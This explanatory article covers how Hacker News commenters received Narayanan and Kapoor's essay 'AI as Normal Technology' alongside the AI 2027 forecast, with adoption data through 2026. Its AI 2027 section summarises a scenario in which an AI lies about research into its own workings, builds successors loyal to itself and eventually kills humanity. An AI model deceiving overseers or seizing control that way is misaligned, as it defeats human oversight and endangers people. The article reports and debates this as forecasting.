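# How Hacker News Received "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025

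## What were Hacker News readers reacting to?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), on April 15, 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and think people can keep control of it throughout. Twelve days earlier, a group of forecasters had released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within three years. Programmers argued about both on Hacker News, a discussion site for people who work in technology.

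### The forum

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, launched Hacker News in February 2007. His company Y Combinator, which funds startups, owns and pays for the site, although Hacker News describes its staff as editorially independent in its FAQ. Anyone can read the site, and people with an account can also submit links, vote and comment.

Votes decide much of what a visitor sees. A new link starts on a page of recent submissions that few people watch, as Dan Moore explained in a conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk. A few early votes can therefore decide whether a story finds an audience. The software ranks each story by dividing its points by a power of the time since submission, so older stories sink. If the power were two, for example, a story twice as old as another would need four times the points to rank equally.

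A story's rank depends on its points and age, but also on user flags, moderators, and software that demotes discussions that look overheated. *How ranking works* (2013) collected the site's top pages every minute and found that controversial stories fell sharply when they reached 40 comments. An article about the Chromebook laptop, for example, dropped from fifth place to twenty-second. The threshold may well have changed since 2013, but a lively dispute about AI can push a story down to where few readers see it.

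The same formula orders the comments. Replies branch beneath the comment they answer, so a good reply to an unpopular comment may end up far down the page. Members who have earned enough points from other users can also vote comments down, which makes their text fade. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *19 items tagged "hacker-news"* that the tree makes new comments hard to spot, which is why he built a small tool in 2024 to list comments by date.

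Commenters on Hacker News select themselves rather than being sampled from a defined population, so their comments are not a poll of programmers. They happened to see the link and cared enough to write something before the thread closed after two weeks. Votes do not correct for this, because the site's staff ask members to vote for stories they find intellectually interesting, and a reader may find an essay interesting and still think it wrong.

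Hacker News also draws commenters from well beyond the young founders of Silicon Valley. *Who posts on Hacker News?* noted that many prolific contributors lived elsewhere, including the head of a security company in Chicago, the head of a backup company in Canada and a number of Europeans. Regular contributors do seem to share a tone, which The New Yorker's *The Lonely Work of Moderating Hacker News* (2019) described as "hyperrational, dispassionate, contrarian, authoritative." On such a forum, objections probably outnumber endorsements in the comments even when many readers approve, because readers who agree can just upvote. The thread is therefore better evidence of which arguments technically minded readers found worth making than of how many people held each view.

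### The essay

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean calling it minor. Both are general-purpose technologies, with uses across most of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast their view with accounts, hopeful or fearful, that treat AI as something like a separate species. Such accounts often center on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

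"AI as Normal Technology" describes present-day AI as a tool, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its effects will build up slowly, and recommends that people treat it as something they can and should control. It argues that this control requires neither drastic policy measures nor technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept one of these claims without the others. Someone might agree that today's chatbots are tools but doubt that their successors in 2035 will be, or might doubt the prediction and still favor the policies.

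The prediction rests on a view about cause and effect, which Narayanan and Kapoor summarized in a guide to the essay in September 2025. They published it in their newsletter, which they had by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. In the guide's simplified version of the thesis, a long causal chain connects improvements in AI to changes in society, and both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it. Individuals, firms and governments therefore have many chances to shape the outcome.

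The chain has four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan followed one example close to the daily work of many Hacker News readers through all four stages.

Invention is the development of new AI methods and capabilities. The example here is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language, the kind behind chatbots. Researchers measure progress at this stage with benchmarks, which are standardized tests. Innovation means building products on those methods, in this case a code editor with AI built in. A benchmark score does not reveal whether such a product is useful, so Narayanan pairs this stage with uplift studies, which measure how much a tool improves people's work. (He makes the same point about law: an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do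 not spend their days answering exam questions.)

Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. In the example, individuals start creating simple apps with AI, and surveys can track how many do. Diffusion is the spread of use through society, along with the changes in organizations, laws and norms that it requires. Narayanan calls the end point "extreme personalization," which presumably means that people routinely have software made to fit their own needs. A change on that scale would show up in economic indicators. His slides call the last two stages "early adoption" and "adaptation," and group both under diffusion.

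Each stage has its own speed limits, and a breakthrough at one stage does not remove the limits at the next. For the same reason, "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes diffusion from deployment, which is only making a capability available to users. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, but that does not determine how many of them use it, for how long or for what purpose.

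The essay has four parts, and Narayanan's slides turn each into a question with a short answer:

- Part I concerns the speed of AI's economic and social effects. The answer is "over decades."
- Part II deals with work in a world of advanced AI, where a growing share of people's jobs consists of controlling AI systems. "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."
- Part III covers risks, namely accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend). On preparedness for catastrophe, the verdict is that "we have work to do but we're on track."
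- Part IV turns to policy. Its central recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it without relying on prevention at the source. The authors also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal.

According to the preface to its newsletter edition, *AI as Normal Technology* is over 15,000 words long, which is a lot for a forum thread to cover. In the same preface, the authors announced that they would expand it into a book. They also told readers that they had "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition" and had not attempted a point-by-point answer to possible objections, so commenters looking for such answers would not always have found them.

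### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His co-author Eli Lifland is the top-ranked forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, according to the scenario's website. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a readable story. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) take over coding and then research. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, by mid-2027 agents called Agent-2 and Agent-3 have automated most of OpenBrain's research and made it ten times faster, so that a year's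 progress takes about five weeks. This leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and then to superintelligence by the end of the year. The plot depends on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the design of the next.

Along the way, the AI becomes misaligned. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), it lies about the results of research into its own inner workings and builds successors loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers discover the deception, but their evidence is inconclusive and China is only months behind. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, the US government deploys the AI throughout its military and administration, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning, and a small committee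 ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence.

The title "AI 2027" suggests more confidence about the year than its authors had. Much of their forecast depends on the arrival of a "superhuman coder," which Lifland defined on a Lawfare podcast as an AI system as good as the best human coder, but much faster and cheaper. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the project's median dates for this milestone were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Lifland replied that the 2028 and 2033 figures came from forecasters who did not write the scenario, which leaves 2030 as his own. Kokotajlo's median was early 2028.

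Lifland defended the title by distinguishing between a median and a mode. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and a mode is the single most likely year. All five authors had a mode of roughly 2027, but some gave only about a 20 percent chance that superhuman coders would exist by then, with the remaining probability spread over many later years. The year 2027 had also been Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, as Lifland repeated in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. When Kokotajlo moved his estimate to a later year, the team had spent more than a year on the project and decided not to revise the story. Lifland acknowledged to Randaly that the team stood to lose credibility if 2027 passed without superhuman coders.

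### A coincidence of dates

The essay followed so soon after the scenario that readers could easily take it for a rebuttal. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in their guide to the essay that the timing was "purely by coincidence." The publication date depended on a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the essay. Narayanan was scheduled to present the paper at Harvard two days later, according to the Berkman Klein Center's event page, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). He and Kapoor credit the timing with a large part of the essay's success, and journalists soon paired the two documents. Prospect magazine set the essay against the predictions of "AI prophets like Kokotajlo" and called it "important, if much less hyped."

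Comparing the essay with AI 2027 is natural but slightly misleading, because they are different kinds of forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor aimed to describe the median outcome, without probabilities. AI 2027, as Dean put it in the discussion under Randaly's post, is a modal forecast, a plausible story from the faster side of what the team expected. This difference in method explains part of the apparent gap between "decades" and "2027", but most of the gap is real, since even a median of 2030 for superhuman coders would mean a very different future from the one in the essay.

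### The essay thread

Hacker News readers had been discussing AI 2027 since its release on April 3, and "AI as Normal Technology" later received its own thread (item 43697717). The comments come from a flattened copy of that thread, which keeps their text but has no usernames, scores or reply structure. We therefore can't tell which comments readers upvoted, and replies can be identified only by their wording. Some quoted text is also missing. For example, one comment contains only the words "Or, put another way:".

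The lack of usernames matters most for identifying replies by the essay's authors. One commenter addressed a question to them and remarked that at least one was "participating in the discussion," so some of the unsigned replies must be theirs. Which ones can only be inferred from the wording, though a few are easy to recognize. The writer who begins "We do try to admit it when we get things wrong," and goes on to disown an earlier view about superintelligence, is almost certainly Narayanan or Kapoor, though the copy doesn't show which. Other replies explain what a sentence in the essay was meant to cover, but an attentive reader could also have written those.

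## How did the reception differ from that of AI 2027?

Commenters in the AI 2027 thread argued mostly about whether to believe the forecast. They asked whether the scenario, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, was plausible, whether its authors were qualified to write it and whether anyone could build enough chips. Commenters in the "AI as Normal Technology" thread did not question its authors' competence and objected more to how the essay framed the subject. The stored copy of the earlier AI 2027 thread shows 949 points and 621 comments, but no such totals survive for the essay thread, so their popularity cannot be compared.

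### The story and the forecasts

Many readers complained that AI 2027 was fiction. The commenter ikerino found the opening reasonable but wrote that the scenario "quickly starts reading like science fiction." Another, infecto, stopped reading before the end and said the metrics displayed beside the text were made up. A third, ks2048, thought the politics showed it was fiction, because the story assumes a White House that reacts sanely to events.

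zmj replied that the AI of April 2025 would also have sounded like science fiction three years earlier, which was before the release of ChatGPT. This is a fair answer to ikerino, since a forecast can sound strange and still come true. It doesn't make the forecast any likelier, though. Another commenter recalled the postwar expectation that everyone would soon have a flying car, which sounded just as strange and came to nothing.

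ddp26 argued that critics of AI 2027 were reacting to the wrong text, because many commenters had read the story but skipped the research papers on its website, which contain the forecasts behind it. The forecasts are probability distributions, and ddp26 thought they also fit a similar story that takes 8 to 10 years instead of two. Allowing for a longer timeline addresses the objections of readers who disputed only the date, but it also makes the forecast harder to refute. One commenter complained that the authors had hedged so thoroughly that nobody could later pin down a false claim.

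### The authors' credentials

superconduct123 asked why the biggest predictions about AI always come from people who aren't deep in the technical side of it. In reply, AlphaAndOmega0 listed the authors' records, beginning with a forecast that Kokotajlo had published in 2021, before OpenAI hired him. The list reminded kridsdale3 of OpenAI's former board, about half of whose members, in kridsdale3's view, had no real experience beyond founding institutes. superconduct123 then explained that the question had been about people who create models or build products with them, "Not all these soft roles." Engineers do make predictions, bpodgursky pointed out, but they have no time to build an audience like Scott Alexander's.

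Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is better evidence than anyone's job title. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called the forecast's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but found those about social effects "overall not directionally correct." Kokotajlo conceded the second point in a podcast discussion with one of them. His record is therefore a reason to take AI 2027 more seriously on what AI will be able to do than on how society will respond, which is where AI as Normal Technology mainly disagrees with it.

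Commenters were easier on Narayanan and Kapoor. No comment in the surviving copy of their thread disputes their expertise, and one critic of their framing called them "quite level-headed and sane." Their newsletter was still called AI Snake Oil at the time, which probably appealed to readers with little patience for hype. At least one of them was also in the thread, which may have kept people polite.

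### Chips, power and China

The most technical exchange began when mchusma said that even the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027 has a robot economy, a cure for aging and brain uploading by 2030. Aurornis replied that AI 2027 started with an exponential curve and invented events to fit it, ignoring physical limits such as how fast manufacturers can make GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

joshjob42 answered with figures from the project's compute forecast. In late 2027 the leading company would run its AI researchers on about 10,000 very large chips, equal in total to about a million of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip in 2025. With a suitably compressed model, each large chip could run about 5,000 copies thinking at human speed, for a total of 50 million human-equivalent workers. Spending would have to grow about tenfold in two and a half years, which joshjob42 considered reasonable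 given the money already flowing in. The weak point was the amount of computing each worker would need, which could easily be 10 to 100 times higher than the forecast assumed, or perhaps even 1,000 times. Yet even at 1,000 times, the same chips would still support 50,000 workers. A shortage of hardware would shrink the scenario without ruling it out, provided that a model of this kind can match a human researcher in the first place.

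tsurba, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that it could. Training data, model size, easy algorithmic ideas and available computing power all seemed to be near the end of their steepest growth. The newest training methods, tsurba added, need a supply of progressively harder problems with scored answers, so they work for coding puzzles but not for most open-ended problems. tsurba expected to find out within two years how wrong this was. Other commenters had related doubts. siliconc0w thought that nobody could build enough power generation by 2027, and PollardsRho compared AI to cars, which have become far more efficient over fifty years without getting close to needing no fuel.

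Commenters on AI 2027 disputed both the accuracy of its claims about China and the motives behind them. porphyra called the scenario "very sinophobic" for suggesting that China would keep falling behind unless it stole American work, when the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Manus had just shown otherwise. MugaSofer disagreed, pointing out that AI 2027 praised DeepSeek's R1 model, put it several months behind OpenAI and blamed the gap on American chip controls, not on Chinese engineers. clayhacks made a better objection, that the scenario left little room for China to catch up in chipmaking even though its government was investing heavily in it. aoanevdus attributed the treatment of China to the intended audience. AI safety advocates often have to persuade American officials who want to speed up in order to beat China, and those officials might be receptive to a story in which careful work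 on alignment helps the United States win.

### Where the thread anticipated the essay

ikerino also asked for an account of "the slowest reasonable pace of development we could expect." layer8 suggested a sudden and permanent plateau, and ddp26 pointed to the slow end of the scenario's own forecasts. Twelve days later "AI as Normal Technology" appeared, and it met the request only in part. Narayanan and Kapoor were describing what they considered the typical outcome, not the slowest one, and their subject was the pace of AI's effects. Capabilities could develop quickly and their account would still stand.

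Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, which separates them from most of the skeptics in the AI 2027 thread. The commenter ahofmann, for example, predicted that LLMs would remain tools and improve somewhat. This sounds much like "AI as Normal Technology", but ahofmann's reason was that the models wrote "good-looking garbage" and would need enormous amounts of computing to do better. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this reasoning in their guide, and they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new readers.

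Two other comments came closer to the essay's reasoning. sivaragavan admired the scenario but thought it understated how much people would resist, expecting political parties to do so for their own motives, whether or not anyone worried about alignment. Another commenter described a sequence much like the essay's four stages: scientific ideas take years to work out, engineering takes years more, and the finished technology then takes yet more years to overcome social inertia, competitors and political repercussions before it spreads.

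### kubb's list

In another branch of the AI 2027 discussion, mitthrowaway2 asked for an intellectual task that AI would still be unable to do by 2027. kubb answered that AI would not be able to write a compelling novel, build a software system that solves a real-world problem, operate heavy machinery, create 3D models or a sprite sheet (a set of matching images for a 2D game), design a building, or teach.

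The replies were mostly counterexamples. lumenwrites linked to AI-made 3D models and reported learning about unfamiliar technology from AI every day. cheevly claimed of sprite sheets that people had been "churning them out with AI since 2023." pixl97 had watched bulldozers at a mine push down a hill mostly by themselves, with a person stepping in when they got stuck. kubb then made the tests harder. For heavy machinery, AI now had to build a stretch of road with an excavator, and for teaching and art, it had to be able to replace a teacher or an artist in 2027. The new tests covered whole jobs rather than single tasks, and much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from that difference.

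Software was the topic most readers could judge from their own work, and they disagreed about it. lumenwrites, a web developer, thought AI was close to automating 60 to 80 percent of the work that had to be done by hand two years earlier. kody reported spending more and more time fixing poor AI code that senior engineers had merged. burningion pointed out that people who couldn't program got much less out of the models than experts who steered them, so the results depended partly on the user's skill.

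abecedarius gave a reason to be wary of any such list. About three and a half years earlier, abecedarius had posted a concrete prediction on Hacker News of what AI would manage in five years. By abecedarius's own reckoning, AI passed that mark around the start of 2025, more than a year early, and almost everyone else in the older discussion had expected less.

### The middle of what?

No comment in the surviving copy of the essay thread mentions AI 2027. Some remarks could apply to it, such as one attributing belief in AI as a "next step" to science fiction, but they could also apply to a lot of other writing.

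That commenter admired the essay for taking a "middle of the road viewpoint" at a time of hype, and noted that steam power, electricity and the transistor had all met with early bursts of enthusiasm and pessimism. A second commenter asked what the essay was in the middle of, and worried that calling a careful position "middle" encourages people to choose sides and pay less attention to evidence. A third thought the answer was obvious, and placed the essay between the view that AI is a useless boondoggle that burns money and energy and the view that it is the dawn of a new era of human existence.

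On that scale the essay sits near the middle. But within months readers were using another scale, with AI 2027 at one end and the essay at the other. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* said that the public saw Narayanan and Kapoor as "the 'AI will be slow' people" and the AI 2027 team as the opposite, and it described this view as roughly right. *Understanding AI as a social technology* also treated the two as the existing debate, but looked for a position that wasn't between them, concerned with how LLMs reshape relations among people.

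Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their guide against taking a middle position between the two documents. They argued that each rests on its own understanding of how technology affects society, so mixing them risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge." By that reasoning, if they are wrong, they are probably wrong throughout. They also denied that their view was the skeptical extreme outside the "Silicon Valley bubble," and suggested that the essay might already be the moderate position some readers were looking for. The first commenter in the Hacker News thread had said much the same in April.

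The warning is right about one central question, which is whether obstacles outside the laboratory will hold back AI that improves itself. That question has a yes-or-no answer, so averaging the two dates doesn't resolve it. But elsewhere in the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reader can coherently adopt their economic argument without their safety argument. Even by their account, then, someone can consistently expect slow economic change and still fear losing control of AI.

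### The joint statement

The guide announced that Narayanan and Kapoor were working on a statement of common ground with the AI 2027 team. Asterisk published it later in 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none.

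Much of the agreement depends on strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), both sides' term for AI that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Both sides regard AI as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and both agree that the result will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade. This is a kind of middle ground, because AI 2027 accepts that the essay's picture holds for a period but expects that period to end.

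Both sides thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 side agreed with that last point "only barely." Kokotajlo's median forecast was then 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033, up to four years later than their forecasts when the scenario came out.

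"AI as Normal Technology" and AI 2027 still disagreed about what high benchmark scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that superhuman results on a coding benchmark would not show that AI could replace software engineers, and they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepted that scores overstate how useful AI is, but by a smaller margin, and treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI research could be automated.

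On policy, the signatories in Asterisk agree that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and data centers. They also agree that developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and that governments need enough expertise to follow what the companies do. They all think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They agree that rapid self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret, even though Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it.

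Both sides consider alignment unsolved and would treat every current AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other means of control can manage the consequences. AI 2027 agrees for weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

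## Did commenters accept that AI's effects will come slowly?

Several commenters in the essay thread accepted the prediction, mostly because earlier technologies had also taken a long time to change people's lives. Others expected little from AI because they thought LLMs were a dead end, which is not the essay's argument. Two commenters raised better objections, one that startups could get around slow organizations and the other that software spreads easily. Evidence from 2026 supports both sides, because AI has improved very quickly while its use at work has grown much more slowly.

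### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect delay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of the lag to safety, because complex models are hard to test against every situation that might arise. As an example, they cite the company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

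People and organizations also need time to change. In the slides, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the electrification of factories, which required new ways of organizing work as well as new machines. Some changes need many parties to agree at once. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

The last source of delay is that AI must learn some things through real use. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a simulated game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which supplies better data for the next version. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever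 AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

### From 40 percent of adults to less than one percent of output

The essay's main numerical example comes from a survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). In August 2024, 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which the essay rounds to 40 percent. But most of them used it infrequently, and it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours.

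To estimate the effect on labor productivity (output per hour worked), Bick and colleagues assumed that AI makes people 25 percent more productive while they use it. An hour with AI then produces as much as 75 minutes without it, which saves 15 minutes. Multiplying by the share of hours gives the essay's range:

- Low estimate: 0.25 × 0.5 percent = 0.125 percent
- High estimate: 0.25 × 3.5 percent = 0.875 percent

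The 25 percent implied by the essay's figures is the median result of five randomized studies of other workers, not a finding of the survey. Bick and colleagues advised caution because results from small experiments may not hold for the whole economy.

The same survey also contains the usual evidence for rapid adoption. Generative AI reached 39.5 percent of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the internet reached 20 percent in two years and the personal computer took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of early computers. Bick and colleagues' breakdown partly supports them, because AI spread faster than the computer at home but about equally fast at work.

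### Two kinds of agreement

Supporters in the thread argued mainly from history. Besides the commenter who recalled the hype around steam power and electricity, another said the same thing had "just happened" with the internet and then smartphones. A third looked forward to "a simultaneously wild and boring ride." These comparisons are a reason to doubt that excitement about a technology shows how quickly its effects will come. But they won't persuade anyone who thinks AI is crucially different from electricity because it can help develop its own successors.

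The most confident supporter expected more people to adopt the authors' predictions as the hype subsided, though it might take "another year or two."

Other commenters were pessimistic about the technology itself. One hoped the "addiction to LLMs" would die off, because companies could never pay for the electricity. The same commenter compared building more data centers to computing with vacuum relays. Another called for "new techniques and algorithms, not new datacenters." A third saw no viable path to making AI "actually smart."

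The essay's argument doesn't depend on any of this being true. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make readers more skeptical of their argument. A commenter who called LLM reasoning "very fragile" was closer to their position, but still thought that failing to find a use for LLMs reflected more on the person than on the models, and that the trick was to make the models work despite their known limitations.

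### Startups and copies

One commenter agreed that people adapt slowly but doubted that this would matter much. If AI makes it easier to start and expand companies in every industry, newcomers could win customers with lower prices and later with better quality. In that case, "existing organizations may not be the bottleneck for change."

Startups would avoid one of the essay's obstacles, since they have no old routines to redesign. But their customers still have to trust them and switch, and a new clinic needs the same licenses as an old one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing delays, because earlier software had already captured much of the available gain, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. Startups should therefore matter most in lightly regulated businesses that sell over the internet, such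 as software, and much less in medicine.

Bick and colleagues found that generative AI use in 2024 was higher in large firms than in small ones. This is only weak evidence about startups, because most small firms are not built on AI, and a few very successful startups could matter more than thousands of ordinary small firms.

Another commenter argued that "software can drive hardware, and software can be endlessly replicated," with results that might surprise people living in the physical world. Copying weakens the argument from self-driving cars, because a company can install what one car has learned in all the others. Developers need to go through the slow period of learning only once, and the technology could spread quickly after that. But companies still have to build the cars, and copying software doesn't make people use programs they already have.

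### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, argued that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had considered only the most conservative. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just ask ChatGPT. Alexander, who is a doctor, cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

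He also thought adoption by AI companies, the government and the military mattered far more than adoption by anyone else. He argued that AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so AI could make their research much faster even if hospitals were slow to adopt it. He added that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

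Alexander was equally doubtful about limits on learning. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that AI needed can't be a fixed limit. He attributed the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of a given amount of experience, and saw no reason for AI to stay below the human level or to stop there. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, but it shows that the history of self-driving cars is a weak guide to how much data future systems will need. The argument works less well for drug trials, where even a very efficient learner has to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

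In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that making AI available does not mean people will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Many doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Different doctors were presumably asked different questions in each survey, so we can't tell from either the 12 percent or the 76 percent figure how much medicine already relies on AI.

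Use of the thinking models later rose dramatically, once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which supports Alexander's side. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation is poor product design, which a company can fix in one update.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI companies couldn't remove most obstacles to powerful AI through better research on their own systems, because those obstacles lie outside the technical design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but conceded in a footnote that such AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

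### What AI could do by late 2026

The commenters who called LLMs a dead end were wrong about the following twenty months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

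In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested whether uncertainty about how long tasks take humans could explain the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, a horizon measured at 10 hours might really be anywhere from a little over 4 hours to 23 hours.

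Models did worse when success was hard to check. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America also reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that they struggled with open-ended tasks. The commenter tsurba had predicted this kind of gap in the AI 2027 thread.

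Alexander's argument about AI companies also gained support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

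The estimate changed their forecasts abruptly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only a slightly shorter forecast in August. By November, all the authors thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

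A lot depends on one estimate that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is roughly right, Narayanan and Kapoor were too confident that self-improving AI was nowhere close, but even then it would not show that the rest of the economy is about to change at the same speed.

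The supporter who expected public opinion to come around to the essay's view in "another year or two" was right for a while. Interest in the essay surged in the summer of 2025, after the release of GPT-5. But the AI 2027 forecasters, at least, moved away from the essay's view in 2026.

### How much people used it

Bick, Blandin and Deming have continued the survey that the essay used as an example into 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their results for all workers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the figures for programmers and similar occupations.

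| Measure (US) | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Work hours assisted, computer and mathematical jobs | 9.2% | 15.1% |

The 4.1 percent dates from a few months after the essay's 0.5 to 3.5 percent, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because the newer series uses the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound. A later version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* already gave a range of 1 to 5 percent. Within the new series, assisted hours rose by about half in six quarters. At that rate they would double roughly every two and a half years and reach half of all work hours around 2033. This is much slower than the growth in METR's time horizons but rather quick for a change that is supposed to take decades,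 although reorganizing companies and laws would take even longer.

Hours saved divided by hours assisted comes to about 23 minutes saved per hour of use in 2024 and 21 minutes in 2026. Both figures are higher than the 15 minutes in the essay's example, but the saving didn't grow even though the models became far more capable. That fits the essay's claim that better models don't automatically produce larger benefits. However, newer users may just be less skilled, and people are not very good at estimating time saved.

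The survey also undercounts work that AI does on its own, because respondents report only the time they spent actively using it. A programmer who gives an agent a day's work might report ten minutes. The undercount will grow if AI can finish longer tasks alone. In computer and mathematical jobs, the assisted share rose from 9.7 to 15.1 percent in the first half of 2026, which may be noise or the start of faster growth.

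Evidence on why people do or don't use AI supports parts of both arguments. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) described adoption as "widespread but shallow." In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks had a majority of workers using it. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries used AI, although a common prediction based on their tasks was 61 percent. The St. Louis Fed pointed to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in such work, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would. Where workers had more freedom, as some laundry and dry-cleaning workers apparently did, they adopted AI at about twice the predicted rate.

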